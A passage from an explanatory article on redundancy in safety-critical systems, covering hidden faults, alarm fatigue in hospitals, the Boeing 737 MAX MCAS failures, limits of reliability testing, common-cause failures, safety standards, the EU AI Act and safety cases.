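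Redundancy can also hide faults. Suppose each of two pumps has a 1% chance of breaking in any week. If staff repair a broken pump within the week, the chance that both break in the same week at least once in a year is about 0.5%. If the second pump takes over so smoothly that nobody notices the first fault until an annual inspection, the chance that both have broken by then is about 17%. The pumps are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether somebody learns of the first fault.

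Sagan's other concerns are about people. Guards, inspectors or doctors may take less care when they know somebody else will check, an effect similar to automation bias. Organisations may also use a new safety margin to take greater risks, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, gave a more hopeful account. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people work under great pressure with few serious accidents, and found that duplicated equipment and overlapping duties helped keep accidents rare. Their examples show that redundancy is compatible with a very good safety record, but not how much of that record it explains, since these organisations also train constantly and encourage staff to report mistakes.

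Perrow's theory is hard to test, because after almost any accident an investigator can describe the system as complex and tightly coupled. The claim about risk-taking is easier to check, at least for drivers. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that compulsory seat-belt laws in US states reduced road deaths, and they found no significant evidence that belted drivers became more dangerous to others. Sagan did not claim that redundancy always fails. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, voting made programs considerably more reliable despite their shared faults.

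The dispute is therefore mostly about how large the effect is, which differs from system to system. Perrow's idea of coupling is still useful for design. Cruise's software allowed a twentieth of a second between stopping and moving, too little time for a human to check. A pause would have loosened that coupling. But if every car pauses for help from the same small staff, cars that used to fail separately could fail together.

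### The Boeing 737 MAX

Conventional software can cause the same problem. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a system called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle more like earlier 737s, which had smaller engines. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAX airliners crashed after false readings from the sensor in use made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people.

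The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than a set amount. Comparing two sensors doesn't show which reading is wrong, but this isn't necessary because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. Boeing also limited how often and how strongly the system can act, so that pilots can always overcome it.

Boeing originally counted on the pilots as the backup, assuming that they would recognise an unwanted nose-down command within seconds. US accident investigators concluded in 2019 that the company had not tested this assumption with the other warnings that a failed sensor sets off. The same sensor fault therefore caused the emergency and distracted the pilots who had to resolve it.

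### Alarms that staff stop answering

Hospital staff must divide their attention among many warnings. In a study published in 2014, Barbara Drew and colleagues counted more than 2.5 million monitor alarms for 461 patients over 31 days in five San Francisco intensive care units. About 380,000 of these alarms were audible. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them to be false.

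Frequent false alarms may lead to alarm fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly or not at all. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues tested this in 2015 with video recordings at a children's hospital. About 87% of the alarms about patients' condition in the intensive care unit, and 99% of those on an ordinary ward, required no action. The more such alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. This is an association, and nurses with many alarms may have been busier, but they responded more slowly in either case.

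A more sensitive monitor can lead a hospital to miss more emergencies if it also raises more false alarms. Suppose one monitor detects 99% of emergencies but raises so many false alarms that nurses respond in time to only 70% of its warnings. The monitor and nurses together catch about 69% of emergencies. With a monitor that detects 95% of emergencies, and whose warnings nurses answer in time 90% of the time, they catch about 86%. Warnings from machine-learning models, such as the Epic Sepsis Model, add to the alarms nurses must handle.

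Removing alarms can be an improvement. Staff at Boston Medical Center changed the default limits on heart monitors and silenced alarms for conditions that needed no response. In 2014 they reported that weekly audible alarms on the trial unit had fallen by 89%, from about 88,000 to 10,000. A project on a single unit is too small to detect rare missed emergencies, so a hospital that copies it should keep counting the events that the silenced alarms would have reported.

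## How can a developer show that the added protection works?

A safeguard can do more harm than good, for example if a fallback drags a pedestrian or nurses stop answering an alarm, so a developer has to show that it prevents more failures than it causes. Testing can show this when failures are fairly common, but it can rarely prove the very low failure rates that aircraft and reactors need. Developers who calculate such rates by multiplying the failure rates of two redundant parts are assuming that the parts fail independently, which is the claim that most needs evidence.

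### How much testing is enough?

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λ*n*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/*n*

| Claimed limit | Failure-free hours needed | One machine running non-stop | 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure per thousand hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 30 hours |
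| One per million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| One per billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,400 years |

A single failure during the test raises the requirement for the middle row to about 4.7 million hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour mission in a billion. Ten copies would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before the first failure. They also checked whether developers could extrapolate from the way software improves as they remove bugs. In one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

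Testing takes less time when a system acts rarely and can process stored inputs quickly. By the same calculation, a system that handles one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A model that reads scans can also work through an archive quickly, but the hospital needs a reliable diagnosis for every scan to check the model's output.

Road testing is also difficult because the software keeps changing. Americans have roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a carmaker would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars do no worse. Waymo's fleet had driven more than 270 million miles by mid-2026, but on many versions of its software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the test miles behind a reliability claim to come from the same version. Otherwise, the developer has to argue separately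 that each update made nothing worse. The fleet's record is much stronger evidence about injury crashes than about deaths, because injury crashes are more common.

Earlier evidence can shorten the tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) develops a method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states how much confidence the existing evidence justifies and then makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that confidence. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program has no faults, and assumes that a faulty program would fail slightly more than once per million hours. About 750,000 failure-free hours, a quarter of the usual requirement, then raise confidence that the program meets the one-per-million limit to 95%. If the initial confidence is only 50%, the requirement barely falls, to 2.9 million hours. Confidence of 90%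 might be reasonable for a short program with a mathematical proof, but it would be hard to justify for a neural network known to make mistakes.

### The tempting shortcut

Redundancy seems to reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a machine has two channels, each able to shut it down alone, and each has handled 3,000 demands without failing. Each channel then has a 95% upper bound of one failure in a thousand demands. If the channels fail independently, multiplying the two bounds gives one failure of the pair in a million demands. To show this directly, the developer would have to test the pair on three million demands.

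The 3,000 demands provide almost no evidence of independence, because neither channel failed, leaving no failures to compare. Even if both channels handled the same demands, the lack of a joint failure shows only that the pair fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. Suppose that each channel really fails once in a thousand demands and that 2% of its failures have a common cause, a beta factor similar to that of the Knight–Leveson programs. The pair then fails about once in 48,000 demands, or 21 times as often as claimed. A run of 3,000 demands would still show no joint failure 94% of the time.

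Butler and Finelli give a similar example with three program versions. Each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and a developer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate more than 300-fold. They conclude that experiments can disprove independence but never confirm it for extremely reliable systems. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also thinks that only relatively modest levels of software reliability can be scientifically justified.

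Their argument is much less discouraging for systems that fail often. A cancer detector that misses one tumour in ten produces plenty of failures to study.

### Evidence about shared failures

The most direct evidence comes from running both components on the same cases and recording each output before the system combines them. The joint failure rate is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

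Suppose detectors A and B each miss 10% of cancers. Out of 1,000 known cancers, A misses 100, and B misses 30 of those. Both detectors therefore miss 3% of the cancers, three times the 1% expected if their errors were independent. A sample of 1,000 cancers gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 4% for this joint miss rate, which is precise enough to decide whether B is worth buying. The developer can use the same records to calculate how much of the possible gain from voting the system achieves.

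Even with this method, the claim of one failure in a million demands is impractical to demonstrate. If A fails once in a thousand demands, the developer must show that B fails on fewer than a thousandth of A's failures. That requires about 3,000 failures of A, with B correct on all of them, and collecting that many failures takes about three million ordinary demands.

Engineers can produce failures faster by injecting faults. They can cover a camera, delay a message or replace a network's output with a wrong one, then check whether the backup handles the failure. Bansal and colleagues did this by replaying commands recorded on an empty road when an obstacle was present. The backup worked when the network failed, but the laser sensor was sound, so the test could not show how often one cause would disable both the network and the backup. To find common causes, engineers should also inject faults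 into whatever the components share, such as a power supply, a map or a clock, although they can test only the faults they have thought of.

Tests under distribution shift can reveal some joint failures that tests on familiar data miss. A developer can keep all the data from one hospital, scanner or city out of training and report the results for it separately. Pooling these results with those from familiar data can hide a serious problem. If two models fail together on 1% of familiar scans and 20% of scans from a new machine, and the new machine supplies 5% of the test set, the pooled rate is just under 2%. At a hospital that owns only the new machine, both models would fail on 20% of scans. Testing more scans from that machine would make this estimate more precise but reveal little about the next new machine, so the number of different sources matters as well as the number of scans.

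The developer should also compare the protected system with one better model that costs the same to build and run. Both should process the same cases, since only cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose that among 10,000 cases, the ensemble alone is right on 60 and the single model alone is right on 40. The ensemble is ahead by 20 cases, but if the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time.

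Each of these tests is incomplete if it covers only the models. Zheng and colleagues point out that a model's strong benchmark results do not show that the whole system behaves correctly or fails safely. They want developers to write down the conditions that each learned component relies on, such as sensor quality and maximum delay. These lists could also help developers find common causes of failure, because if two components rely on the same condition, both could fail when it no longer holds.

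### Was the monitor right to intervene?

A runtime monitor's failures are harder to count than a detector's because the monitor changes what happens next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned action or intervenes. If the monitor allows a dangerous action, the recordings that follow usually reveal the mistake. If it brakes and no crash follows, it may have prevented one or stopped the car for no reason. Analysts then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends partly on their simulation.

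Salako and Muhammad show that a log which records failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to interpret it cautiously. In their invented example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two misses and two false alarms. If only 20 of those decisions called for an intervention, the monitor missed a tenth of the dangerous situations, even though it averaged only one error per 12,500 decisions.

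Consecutive decisions also resemble each other. A monitor that checks the road ten times a second makes 50,000 decisions in 83 minutes, perhaps all on one road in one kind of weather. The developer cannot treat them as 50,000 independent tests.

### What the safety standards ask

Engineers had to deal with these limits long before machine learning, and their standards treat independence as something to justify.

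| Document | Field | Current edition |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | Second, 2010 |
| ISO 26262 | Electronics in road vehicles | Second, 2018 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | First, 2024 |
| SAE ARP4761A | Safety assessment of civil aircraft | Revision A, 2023 |

IEC 61508 handles random hardware faults with failure rates and common-cause estimates such as the beta factor. For design faults, including software bugs, it relies mainly on the rigour of the development process, which it grades in levels. Two elements at one level can together count as at most one level higher, and only if the developer justifies their independence with an analysis of common causes. Neighbouring safety levels differ by a factor of ten in the permitted failure rate, so this credit is far smaller than the factor of a thousand in the two-channel calculation.

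The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* lists new requirements on common-cause failures in Part 2, which covers hardware and whole systems. Voting on that part closed on 13 November 2026. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists new requirements in Part 1 on the independence of safety assurance activities. These concern the separation between the people who check a system and those who build it, which does not guarantee that the system's components will fail independently.

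ISO 26262 lets carmakers divide a strict safety requirement between two elements and develop each to a lower level. They must first analyse dependent failures, which include failures with a common cause and failures that spread from one element to another. According to the standard, duplicate copies of the same software are generally not independent enough. The same objection should apply to a deep ensemble, since its members share a design and training data. ISO has a working draft, *WD 26262-7.2*, to replace at least one part of the 2018 edition. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the car standards to AI and, according to Salako and Muhammad, gives guidance on building a convincing safety argument.

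Aviation rules require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe and that catastrophic failures be extremely improbable, which engineers usually interpret as less than one per billion flight hours. Under ARP4761A, engineers who multiply two failure probabilities also check that the failures are independent. They look for equipment installed in the same area, outside events such as fire or a burst tyre, and shared mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance. DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, calls for stricter development and checking as the consequences of failure become worse, without assigning the software a failure rate. This avoids the impossible task of testing software long enough to confirm such a low failure rate, but it leaves the actual rate unknown.

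### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act encourages redundancy in high-risk systems but does not require it. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, such systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and developers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The accompanying explanation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, describes a fail-safe plan as a way for a system to interrupt its operation safely. The article sets no failure rate and does not mention independence between components or common causes of failure. A developer could therefore add a second model that makes the same mistakes as the first and call it technical redundancy, but that alone would not show that the system was resilient.

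The article does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws give enough protection to replace parts of the Act, including Article 15.

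Cars and aircraft fall under a separate part of the Act, and the 2026 amendment moved machinery there too. Article 15 does not apply to these products directly. Instead, EU lawmakers have to add similar requirements to the rules for each sector.

Developers also lack an agreed way to show that they comply. The law would presume that they comply if they followed a harmonised standard, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. Hospitals have duties too. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, class most clinical AI tools as high-risk and expect hospitals to validate them at each site. This check could have exposed the low scores on Philips images in St. Gallen before anybody relied on them.

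### Safety cases

No single test or standard shows whether a protected system is safe enough, so developers in several industries combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. The argument breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

A hospital might claim that one radiologist with software misses no more cancers than two radiologists. It would have to show that the software works on the hospital's machines, that the radiologist catches enough of the software's misses, and that staff will repeat the tests when a new machine arrives. Setting out these claims is useful partly because it shows which ones lack evidence. The hospital might have excellent accuracy figures for the software but no data on how often its radiologists catch the misses.

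Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor that began operating in 1995, has two systems that can each shut it down, one computer-based and one that uses no computers. The difference in technology supports the claim that one software fault cannot disable both. Under its assessment principles, the British nuclear regulator generally rejects any claim that common causes will disable a redundant system less than once in 100,000 demands, and it suggests a weaker claim for complex or novel designs. Under such a limit, a developer could not claim that the two-channel machine fails only once in a million demands, however many demands each channel had separately handled without failure.

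AI developers have begun to use safety cases as well. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, completed one in April 2025 before it ran trucks between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put an observer back in that seat because the trucks' manufacturer asked it to, although Aurora maintained that safety did not require one. Under the September 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

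Critics such as Nancy Leveson, who ran the multi-version experiment with John Knight, object that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod supports this objection. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had recently prepared a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

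Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases". Other defenders want the argument to include the evidence against it. Under Assurance 2.0, an approach described by Salako and Muhammad, developers deal explicitly with "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. This answers the criticism only if somebody with no stake in the result looks for the defeaters, because a team that believes its system is safe may list only the ones it can dismiss. For two redundant models, an obvious defeater is a case on which both fail. The developer can state before release how many such cases would invalidate the claim of independence, and then count them in service.
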